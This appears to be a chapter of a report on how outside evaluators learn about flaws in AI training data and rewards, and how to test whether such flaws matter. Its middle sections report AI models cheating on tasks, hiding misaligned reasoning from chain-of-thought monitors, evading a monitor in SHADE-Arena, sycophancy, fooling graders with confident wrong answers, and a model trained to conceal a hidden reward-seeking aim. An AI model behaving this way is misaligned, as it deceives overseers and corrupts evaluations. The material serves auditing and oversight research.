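Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks, so the usual report would list both at 80%. Model A passes ten of the 82 faulty tasks, and Model B passes 40. On the remaining 418 tasks, A solves 390, or 93.3%, while B solves 360, or 86.1%. These scores show that A is better at the tasks with fair tests, and they give the evaluator a reason to check whether B had seen the answers to the faulty ones.

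## What AI developers tell evaluators about training

Anyone who downloads a public test set can look for mistakes in it, which is how outsiders found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Training data and reward signals are harder to check because, at most leading companies, only employees can see them. Outside evaluators mostly have to rely on what the developer publishes or agrees to tell them.

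### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe building, releasing and monitoring their flagship models. The average score was about 41 out of 100. Companies did worst on the five indicators covering the properties of their training data: its size, languages and subject areas, outside access to it, and instructions for replicating it. On these five, companies earned 15% of the available points on average, and eight of the 13, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, earned none.

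IBM earned all five available points on this topic, half of the total awarded. The other 12 companies together earned five out of a possible 60, and four of those points were for stating how much data they had used. An evaluator can learn very little about a dataset's flaws from its size. None of the five indicators covers known errors, so a developer could earn full marks without mentioning that a tenth of its labels are wrong.

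Companies did somewhat better, at 31%, on disclosing how they acquired their data, which includes naming the main sources and publishing their instructions to annotators. But no company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, so readers have the scores but not the information needed to rule out leakage.

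Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's public summary, reports an average score 17 points below the previous year's. That probably overstates the decline, because the researchers replaced or rewrote all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. But companies did cooperate less. Of those the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. The scores also describe the flagship models of May 2025, which companies have since replaced. The most stable finding is secrecy about data, which the 2023 and 2024 editions also reported.

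Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. This is plausible, but IBM's perfect score on both data topics suggests that companies have some choice.

The main public document about a model is usually its system card, a report on how the developer tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 120 pages long, with three paragraphs on the training data and process. Those paragraphs list the kinds of source, such as public web pages, paid contractors and users who opted in, and mention that Anthropic removed duplicates. They give no proportions or error rates, so an evaluator could not work out how much of the models' behaviour depends on contractors' labels, or how reliable those labels are.

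Elsewhere the card does report a specific data flaw. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because it had trained on published transcripts from Anthropic's research into models that pretend to be well behaved. Anthropic found that this happened only in rare contexts and largely eliminated it. The company can evidently describe a flaw in its training data without revealing the rest of the dataset.

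### METR's assurance checklist

Evaluators can also ask developers about training. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review a report on "sabotage risk". In the report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a later catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the assurance checklist METR sent Anthropic, a list of assumptions about the model and its training. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.

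The table paraphrases the assumptions most relevant to training and testing. The right-hand column gives the mistake an evaluator might make if each assumption were false.

| Assumption METR asked Anthropic to confirm | Possible mistake if it is false |
|---|---|
| No training aimed to silently reduce a capability that the company's safety thresholds cover | Taking a suppressed ability for a missing one |
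| No reward signal directly penalised the model's written reasoning for mentioning deception, cheating or similar behaviour | Taking clean reasoning as evidence of good behaviour |
| Nobody had seen the model, or any earlier version of it, perform badly on purpose, and monitoring would have caught this | Taking a low score as the limit of the model's ability |
| Nobody knows of a reason why test results would be especially misleading | Missing leakage or another flaw that staff know about |
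| METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | Underestimating the model |
| Nobody has withheld other information essential to judging the model's dangerous capabilities | Reaching a conclusion that staff could have corrected |

With this format, developers don't have to guess what future readers will need, as they do when writing a datasheet. METR started from the conclusion it wanted to test and asked about the assumptions it expected that conclusion to depend on. A developer who knows that one of these assumptions is false also has to say so or lie, whereas someone filling in a datasheet can leave a box empty. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

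The item about misleading test results is the most likely to reveal an ordinary data flaw, but it exempts problems that are common knowledge about language models and their evaluations. Most researchers know that test questions leak into training data, so a developer could honestly confirm the assumption without mentioning a particular leak. A separate question about overlap with each test METR planned to use would close this gap.

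METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, only confirm that the company had given them. After reading them and the unredacted report, it asked for more detail on five matters:

1. How had Anthropic checked that its automatic monitors were accurate?
2. What had staff observed about the deceptive persona, and how well had their fixes worked?
3. How had they calculated the increase in computing power between models?
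4. How much pressure had training put on the model's written reasoning?
5. Had any employee blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it?

Anthropic provided evidence on the first two. It gave a little information about computing power and later added more, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. On whistleblowing, it said it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. Anthropic corrected one of its answers in response to the fourth question.

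To check for misrepresentation, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR could approach other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the checklist. This only weakly supports the answers as a whole, because one employee is unlikely to have first-hand knowledge of every part of training. An interview may also miss an honest mistake that the employee shares.

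### The answer that changed

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators read this text for signs that a model intends to cheat or has noticed it is being tested. If training also lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can earn more reward by cheating less or by no longer mentioning it. An evaluator who reads only the reasoning cannot tell which has happened.

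For example, a model might cheat on 100 of 1,000 tasks and mention it in 90 of them. After training with the penalty, it might still cheat on 100 tasks but mention it in only nine. An evaluator who counts the mentions would wrongly conclude that cheating had fallen by 90%. An evaluator who knew about the penalty would treat nine as a minimum and check the model's actions for cheating.

In its checklist answers, Anthropic at first described the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning as negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the final version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that training probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It attributes the confusion to internal miscommunications that "became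 clear only in response to questions from METR".

The checklist revealed a flaw that the people writing the risk report had not properly understood. Somebody at Anthropic presumably knew how the reward worked, but that knowledge had not passed between teams. The company had no strict policy against such pressure at the time. Anthropic reports moving away from it in its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and credits METR with speeding up some of the changes.

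The correction affected METR's assessment but not its conclusion. All three of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's ability to commit sabotage relied to some extent on reading its reasoning. METR objected that the model might have learned to keep quiet about misaligned aims without having to plan to do so in writing, and classed this as a significant issue. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage, an argument that would not hold for a more capable model.

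### When the reward code could see the reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed a similar flaw with a different cause in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic had tried to keep the model's reasoning away from the reward signal, but a technical error in some training environments gave the reward code access to that reasoning.

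The error affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. The affected episodes were all in three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. According to Anthropic, the error also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, and its tests were inconclusive. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models that wrote long reasoning almost never did, but a more capable model might do better even without the error. On a second test of the same kind, Mythos Preview's results were close to those of earlier models. It was also less reliable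 than Opus 4.6 at keeping a secret password when an interrogator tried to extract it over a long conversation.

The effects may also pass from one model to the next. Mythos Preview began its training by imitating reasoning written by earlier Claude models, which had imitated even earlier ones. Some of the models at the start of that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Correcting the reward code therefore does not guarantee that the next model will be free of the effects, and a lineage record for this flaw would need to link each model to the ones that imitated its reasoning.

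#### The criticism and a reply

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats the errors as evidence about how Anthropic works. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) A separate technical error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its procedures after finding that error. It also praises Anthropic for reporting the errors, and notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety does not rely heavily on the model's reasoning.

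Redwood thinks that reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a one in 4,000 chance (0.92^100) of including none of them. The reader would still have to know that the reward code was not supposed to receive reasoning. A sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any episode affected by the smaller error.

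A reader of the criticism objected that the exposure probably did no harm. Computer use, office work and science problems are judged on whether the model completed the task, so the reward code was unlikely to score the reasoning even if it had access to it. That is a good argument where the reward comes from a simple program, such as one that checks whether a file exists. It is weaker where another model assigns the reward, because that model may give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning includes a plan to cheat. Anthropic reports that the code with access to the reasoning included preference models in some cases, and that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning. How much harm the error did depends largely on how many episodes exposed the reasoning to a preference model.

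#### What a confident answer leaves out

An assurance checklist would probably not have caught this error before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. Staff could have sincerely answered no if asked whether any reward signal had penalised the model's reasoning. Evaluators therefore have reason to ask how the developer checked and how many episodes the check covered.

Redwood describes an automatic check that a developer could run. The developer takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning, and calculates the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code is reacting to the reasoning. If the developer tests 30,000 random episodes and finds no such change, it can be about 95% confident that the problem affects fewer than one in 10,000 episodes. That result would be much more useful to an evaluator than an unsupported assurance.

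Anthropic already provides figures of this kind for another part of its training process. It checks training environments in advance for tasks that a model could cheat on, then monitors episodes during training to catch what the check missed. In a staff test on realistic examples of cheating, a key part of the monitoring caught about 90% of them. It did not reliably catch a case in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. An outside evaluator who read this would know to check for confident wrong answers.

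### A new reward without a new test

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, added a reward based on users' ratings. This reward worked as OpenAI had designed it. In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone.

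None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also had not specifically asked the experts who tried out the model by hand to look for sycophancy. Some of these experts had doubts anyway, and OpenAI has since said it was wrong to set them aside. It also committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when the metrics look good.

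An evaluator could have asked the people who added the user ratings which reward signals were new since the last release, what bad habits each might encourage, and which test would detect those habits. For the user ratings, the answer to the last question would have been "none". It is easier to see in hindsight that people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, but an evaluator can notice a missing test beforehand.

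The same question might have helped with OpenAI's goblins, though less reliably. Staff could have mentioned the reward for a "Nerdy" personality, but they were very unlikely to predict that it would favour mythical creatures.

### What auditors find when they have the data

An evaluator with access to the training data may be able to find a flaw that nobody has reported. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly Anthropic researchers, tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a hidden aim and then challenged four teams to find it.

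The researchers invented 52 odd preferences of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They had a language model write documents describing these preferences as real, and trained the target model on those documents. They then rewarded the target model for catering to 47 of the 52. It also began to cater to the other five, which suggests it had picked up a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this.

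None of the four teams knew about the aim or the training. Three had the model itself and a representative sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the aim. A small part of the training data revealed the aim by describing the preferences. The fastest team found this part with a tool for identifying concepts inside a model, but the researchers concluded that a simpler search of the documents by meaning would have worked too.

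The result is limited evidence because it comes from only four teams and one model. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also varied in size and background. The three successful teams had access to the model's internal workings as well as its data, so the result does not isolate the value of the data.

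The task was also unusual in ways that could make it harder or easier than finding a real data flaw. Training the model to conceal its aim made the aim harder to find, but the documents spelled out the preferences in words, which made it easier. Few real data flaws come with a written description. For example, the chest X-ray labels did not mention drains, so a text search would not have revealed the drain shortcut.

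Anthropic's sabotage report cited this exercise and a later one with the same model as evidence that its audits could catch hidden aims. METR thought this might overstate the exercises' value. It wasn't surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, could catch behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger, and it thought the results showed little about whether audits would catch rarer or more sophisticated problems. That seems right, because a representative sample is good for finding a flaw that appears throughout the data but could easily miss one that affects a few episodes in 100,000.

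Even so, the three successful teams had access to training data, which outside evaluators seldom get. METR's list of the non-public material from its review of the sabotage report includes only drafts, internal assessments, sample data from tests and answers to questions, with no sample of the training data.

### Questionnaires and the case for deeper access

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in much the same way as in its earlier reviews. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including a version without the usual safeguards, and to its unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to the main claims in a questionnaire from an earlier METR project. Reusing a questionnaire saves work and makes changes between models easier to spot, as long as staff recheck each old answer before repeating it.

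METR relied partly on the fact that OpenAI had not trained against the model's reasoning. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It estimated how long a task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure, but a model that had learned to conceal its cheating could have pushed the estimate towards the higher one without METR noticing.

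METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse misbehaviour. But METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only be better at evading the monitors. It believes that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its report. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR cautions readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

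#### What deeper access could add

By late 2026, some evaluators were working inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

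Access during training would also let outsiders examine a reward signal before the model is finished, when the signal is still easy to correct. METR began its official review of the sabotage report in August 2025, after Anthropic had released Opus 4. METR's questions could change the report and Anthropic's later practices, but not how Opus 4 had been trained.

| Arrangement | What an evaluator can learn about data and rewards | Who can withhold or remove text |
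|---|---|---|
| System card | Kinds of source and any flaws the developer chooses to report | The developer |
| METR's 2025 checklist at Anthropic | Answers about specific assumptions, follow-up evidence and employees' accounts | Anthropic reviewed METR's text; METR could not publish the answers |
| METR's questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol | Updated answers, which METR could compare with the model's unedited reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the report |

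#### What redaction removes

Developers tend to redact details about their data and training. In Anthropic's sabotage report, the redacted passages covered how the company filters its training data, how it trains its models and how the models differ between generations. METR read the full text and agreed that most of this was commercially sensitive and that the public would gain little from seeing it. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked where every redaction was made.

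Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators can tell each other. METR needed Anthropic's permission to discuss an early version of Opus 4 with Apollo Research, which had tested it. Without such permission, two evaluators could each find part of a problem without knowing about the part the other had found.

A developer can often disclose a flaw's effect while keeping the technique secret. When METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted material on differences between its models, the company added a description of what it had shared without publishing the figures. It could likewise disclose a faulty reward by stating the kind of task affected, the share of episodes, and whether test results are likely to be too high or too low. Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos Preview includes the kind of task and the share of episodes, and it reveals very little about how to build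 a competing model.

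## Turning a reported flaw into a test

A reported flaw gives an evaluator a reason to doubt a score, but doesn't show that the flaw affected the model being evaluated. A model may ignore a shortcut available to it, and a group that rarely appears in the training data may be no harder for it than the rest. To find out, the evaluator needs a test whose result would change if the flaw affected the model.

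| Reported flaw | Test | The flaw matters if | The flaw probably doesn't matter if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-sampled group | Score a slice of that group separately | Accuracy is clearly lower than elsewhere | Any gap is small, even after allowing for chance |
| Label artifact | Hide part of the input (a partial-input baseline) | Accuracy stays well above chance, and the full model ignores changes to the part that was hidden | The full model's answers follow those changes |
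| Suspected shortcut | Edit only the suspected cue and compare each pair of cases | Answers change with the cue | Answers stay the same |
| Label errors | Have experts relabel a random sample | The corrected score would change the decision | The decision is the same across the plausible range of corrected scores |
| Proxy label | Compare the model's output with a second measure of the outcome | People with the same output differ systematically on the second measure | The two measures agree equally well for every group |
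| Leakage | Remove the overlapping items and rescore | The suspect model loses more than comparison models | All the models lose about the same |

Before running any of these tests, the evaluator should decide how large a difference would change the decision at stake, and set that as the tolerance. The evaluator can treat the flaw as harmless to that decision only if the whole margin of error around the measured difference falls within the tolerance. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a very small test will almost never detect a significant difference.

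### How many cases a slice needs

For a slice of n cases on which the model's accuracy is p, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points for 100 cases and 2.5 points for 1,000. Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 adults and 74% on 100 children. The gap is six points with a margin of about nine, so the model could be anywhere from 15 points worse on children to three points better. If the evaluator tolerates a gap of up to five points, this result neither confirms the flaw nor rules it out. The evaluator would need about 1,100 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 75%.

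If an under-sampled group has fewer than 1,100 cases, the evaluator has to collect more or report that the model's accuracy on the group is unknown. Researchers have often done neither. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh et al., 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021 and found that few split their scores by subgroup and most gave no error bars.

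Testing many slices can produce false alarms. If a model is equally good on 20 slices, about one will still look unusual at the 95% level by chance. A slice can also differ from the rest in more than one way. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises checking, for example, that a slice of older patients doesn't also come mostly from one slide scanner. Chest drains caused this kind of confusion in the X-ray research on men and women.

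### Hiding part of the input

The best-known partial-input baselines come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one new sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the new sentences without the captions. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

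The workers' habits had revealed the labels. Like negations, "sleeping" suggested a contradiction, and half of the sentences with at least 12 words belonged to the "neither" class. Sentences that followed from the caption often contained "animal" or "outdoors", perhaps because the example in the workers' instructions did too. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran this test on ten datasets and recommended that future dataset reports include it. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar artifacts in sentences written by language models, so replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem.

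Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove the rest from both the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

The result is easier to interpret after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

share available without the hidden part = (partial score − chance) / (full score − chance)

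The best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI scored 86.5%, so the share is (67.0 − 34.3) / (86.5 − 34.3), or about 63%. A model could therefore have made nearly two thirds of the improvement over guessing without reading the caption. This doesn't show that the full model did so, and it still scored 72.7% on the items that the simple classifier got wrong, which it could hardly have done from the same clues alone.

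A low partial-input score doesn't show that a dataset is free of misleading clues, because a test that hides one of two sentences cannot find a clue that depends on both. Feng and colleagues trained a stronger classifier that scored 70.1% on SNLI without the captions. When they added only the last noun of each caption, its accuracy rose to 74.6%. In one example, the noun "camera" helped the classifier predict that a boy was not crying, presumably because people smile for photographs.

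#### Large models can work out what is missing

Today's language models complicate this test because they can infer the hidden part. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some models used the shortcut of picking the odd one out, but others tried to infer the question. When a model tried this and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. To separate shortcuts from inference, *BenchMarker* flags an item only if models answer correctly without the question and their guess at the question is wrong.

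Questions about images have the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) withheld the images from six benchmarks, and four leading models from 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat both the leading models and the radiologists' average without seeing an X-ray.

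The 70–80% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing would score 20% on average, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 57%.

For the same reason, evaluators should be cautious about Asadi and colleagues' proposal to delete every question that any tested model answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of the microscopy questions. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. GPT-5.1 scored below chance (15.4%) on the remaining questions, so the deletion seems to have left a disproportionate share of questions whose wording misleads the model.

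It is simpler to keep every question and report accuracy with and without the image. The evaluator should compare the two scores separately for each subject, since the gain from the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026). The evaluator should also leave the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so that version of the test can underestimate the problem.

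### Changing one thing at a time

A partial-input baseline shows whether a shortcut exists. To find out whether the model uses it, the evaluator changes one part of a case, leaves everything else alone and compares the model's answers on the original and edited cases.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 600 items, half of them from SNLI, that a simple or partial-input model had answered correctly, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. In one item, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara. The second sentence, about riding an ox in a desert, stayed the same but was now true instead of false. A model relying on that sentence alone would give its old answer and be wrong.

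The full model's predictions mostly followed the edits. On five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, it was right 76–90% of the time. On the sixth, where a sentence that might be true became definitely true, it was right only 42% of the time. The paper describes the model as consistently above 70%, which is incorrect for this sixth kind. Each kind had 50 items, so the 42% has a margin of error of about 14 points, but it is still clearly lower than the other results. The artifact therefore mattered less than the 67% baseline had suggested, though the test does not rule out that the model relies on it to some extent.

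For images, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares the real image with a blank one, a shuffled one, no image and a similar image from another case. The similar image is the most useful comparison for testing a suspected shortcut. A model may change its answer when given a blank image only because its training data had none, whereas a swapped X-ray still looks like an ordinary X-ray.

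### Correcting a score for wrong labels

To measure label errors, experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. Suppose they check 500 items and find 30 wrong labels, or 6%. If there are only two classes and the label errors are independent of the model's errors, the general formula for wrong labels simplifies to

true accuracy = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

where m is the measured accuracy and e the share of wrong labels. A measured 89.6% with 6% wrong labels then implies (0.896 − 0.06) / 0.88, or 95%. The 6% has its own margin of about two points, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 93% to 97%. If the model needs 90% to be useful, the label errors don't affect the decision. If it needs 95%, the evaluator has to relabel more items.

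Independence fails when the model has learned the labellers' mistakes, or when the same blurred images are hard for both the model and the labellers to classify. If r is again the rate at which the model matches the wrong labels, true accuracy with two classes is exactly m + e(1 − 2r). For this model, that could be anywhere from 83.6% to 95.6%. The simple formula's 95% is near the top of that range, so if independence fails, true accuracy is likely to be lower.

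The earlier model that matched 60% of the wrong labels shows how large the mistake can be. The simple formula would correct its measured accuracy from 91.0% to 96.6%, but its true accuracy with two classes is 89.8%. The evaluator can check for this by counting how many of the 30 wrong labels the model matched. Two matches would be consistent with independence, but 18 would not. A corrected score above 100% also proves that an assumption is wrong.

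### Proxy labels and leaked items

Relabelling can't fix a proxy label, because each label may correctly record the wrong thing. The evaluator needs a second measure closer to what the model is supposed to predict. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* recounts the best-known case, in which Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm using health costs in place of health needs systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. An evaluator warned about such a label could group patients by risk score and compare the diagnosed illnesses of different populations within each group. If patients from one population are sicker than others with the same score, the score understates their needs. If they are equally sick, the proxy may be good enough for this use, provided the diagnoses are not biased in the same way as the costs.

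To test for leakage, the evaluator removes the test items that overlap with the training data and recalculates the score. The drop alone is hard to interpret because the overlapping items may be easier than the rest. Suppose 300 of 1,000 items overlap. Without them, the suspect model falls from 82% to 75%, while models that never trained on those items fall from 78% to 76%. The best estimate of the benefit from leakage is then five points, the difference between the two drops. If the suspect model had also fallen by only two points, there would be no sign that the leaked items had helped it.

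This test depends on finding the overlap. If the developer won't share its training data, the evaluator can search the web for the test items, as *BenchMarker* does. The tool found 47% of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, online. On a sample that people had checked by hand, its best version was usually right when it reported a match, but it missed many copies. A search that finds no matches is therefore weak evidence that the test items didn't leak into the training data.

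### Software that looks for shortcuts

G-AUDIT is a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that looks for possible shortcuts in medical datasets before anyone trains the final model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the two numbers it calculates for each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. Detectability measures how well a model can work out the attribute from the image, text or table. An attribute is most likely to become a shortcut if both are high.

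The researchers tested it on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size can indicate which camera or clinic took the picture, though it is not a medical fact. The tool could still detect the original size after the researchers had resized all the images.

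To see how much a utility as low as 0.05 could matter, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it tracked the diagnosis, and trained a model on each version. They then tested the models on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was always visible and its link to the diagnosis was completely reversed.

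G-AUDIT can test only attributes that someone has recorded. Its creators suggest that it would have found the chest-drain shortcut automatically, but the NIH collection didn't record drains, so someone would first have had to suspect them. A flaw report can therefore help G-AUDIT's users by identifying which attribute to record. An expert also has to interpret the results, because a symptom that really indicates the disease will also score high on both measures.

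### From a flaw entry to a finding

The following entry is invented, but its flaw resembles an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. In that example, photographs from a cancer clinic often include a ruler because doctors use one to track a tumour's growth.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected slice | Malignant lesions photographed with a ruler |
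| Size | Rulers appear in 60% of malignant images and 15% of benign ones |
| Direction of the effect | Scores are too high for use without rulers |
| How it was found | A nurse noticed it while sorting the images |
| Date and status | March 2026; not fixed |
| Owner | The head of image collection |
| Test that would show it | Crop out the ruler and compare the model's answers |

The evaluator takes 400 malignant photographs with a ruler along one edge and makes two copies of each, one with the ruler cropped out and one with the same amount cropped from the opposite edge, in case cropping alone affects the model. The evaluator sets the tolerance at three points.

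| Version | Lesions detected | Newly missed | Newly detected | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 (90%) | | | |
| Ruler cropped out | 328 (82%) | 38 | 6 | −8 ± 3 points |
| Opposite edge cropped | 358 (89.5%) | 7 | 5 | −0.5 ± 1.7 points |

Because the same lesions appear in every version, the margin depends on how many answers changed. If b lesions are newly missed and c newly detected, it is

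1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the cropped ruler, this gives a margin of 3.2 points, so the true loss is probably between 5 and 11 points. The whole range exceeds the tolerance, which confirms that the flaw matters. The control crop had little effect, so the ruler is the likely cause. A loss of one point, with a margin of 1.5, would have shown that the flaw didn't matter for these lesions.

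Evaluators could then write in their report: "The model detected 82% of these malignant lesions when the photograph had no ruler, and 90% when it had one (400 lesions; difference 8 points, 95% interval 5 to 11)." A clinic whose patients will send in phone pictures can act on that result, but not on a warning that "the training data may contain artifacts."

### Evaluators may test only for the reported flaws

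One objection to telling evaluators about flaws is that they may stop looking for others. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students a made-up dataset of body mass index and daily steps. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a gorilla. Some students were given three specific hypotheses to test, and others were only asked what they concluded from the data. The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times higher for the students who weren't given hypotheses.

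This is weak evidence about evaluators, since the study had only 33 students and the result was barely significant. A published response, *The data-hypothesis relationship*, also objects that spotting an irrelevant gorilla is not much like making a scientific discovery. Still, an evaluator with a list of flaws and a deadline is in a similar position to the students who had hypotheses.

A dataset can also pass every planned test and then fail a new one. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, checked mammogram collections with classifiers given no medically useful information. They planned to stop and investigate if any AUC reached 0.60. In one collection, the dimensions of the image files alone separated suspicious scans from normal ones with an AUC of up to 1.0. Part of another collection passed the planned checks, with AUCs of 0.50 for file dimensions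 and 0.58 for image texture. The researchers then tested the serial number in each patient's identifier, which predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.99. A model given only the image can't read that number, so it may never become a shortcut, but none of the planned checks had revealed the pattern.

Some of the evaluators should examine the model's errors and write down what they find before they see the list of reported flaws. Only some should work this way, because withholding the list from everyone would waste what the data team knows. Every dataset should also get a few routine checks, such as a partial-input baseline, whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

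Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both groups missed. Suppose the data team reported ten flaws and the blind evaluators found six, including four of the ten. The evaluators found 40% of the reported flaws, so they may have found about 40% of all flaws, which would put the total at 15. Since the two lists contain 12 different flaws, about three would remain undiscovered. That estimate is probably too low, because both groups tend to notice the most obvious flaws, and it is very uncertain with such small numbers.

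### Developers may train to pass the test

If a developer knows that the evaluator will crop out rulers, it can train the model on cropped photographs. This is good if the model stops relying on rulers, but bad if it only learns to handle the particular images in the test or starts relying on another clue, such as the clinic's lighting.

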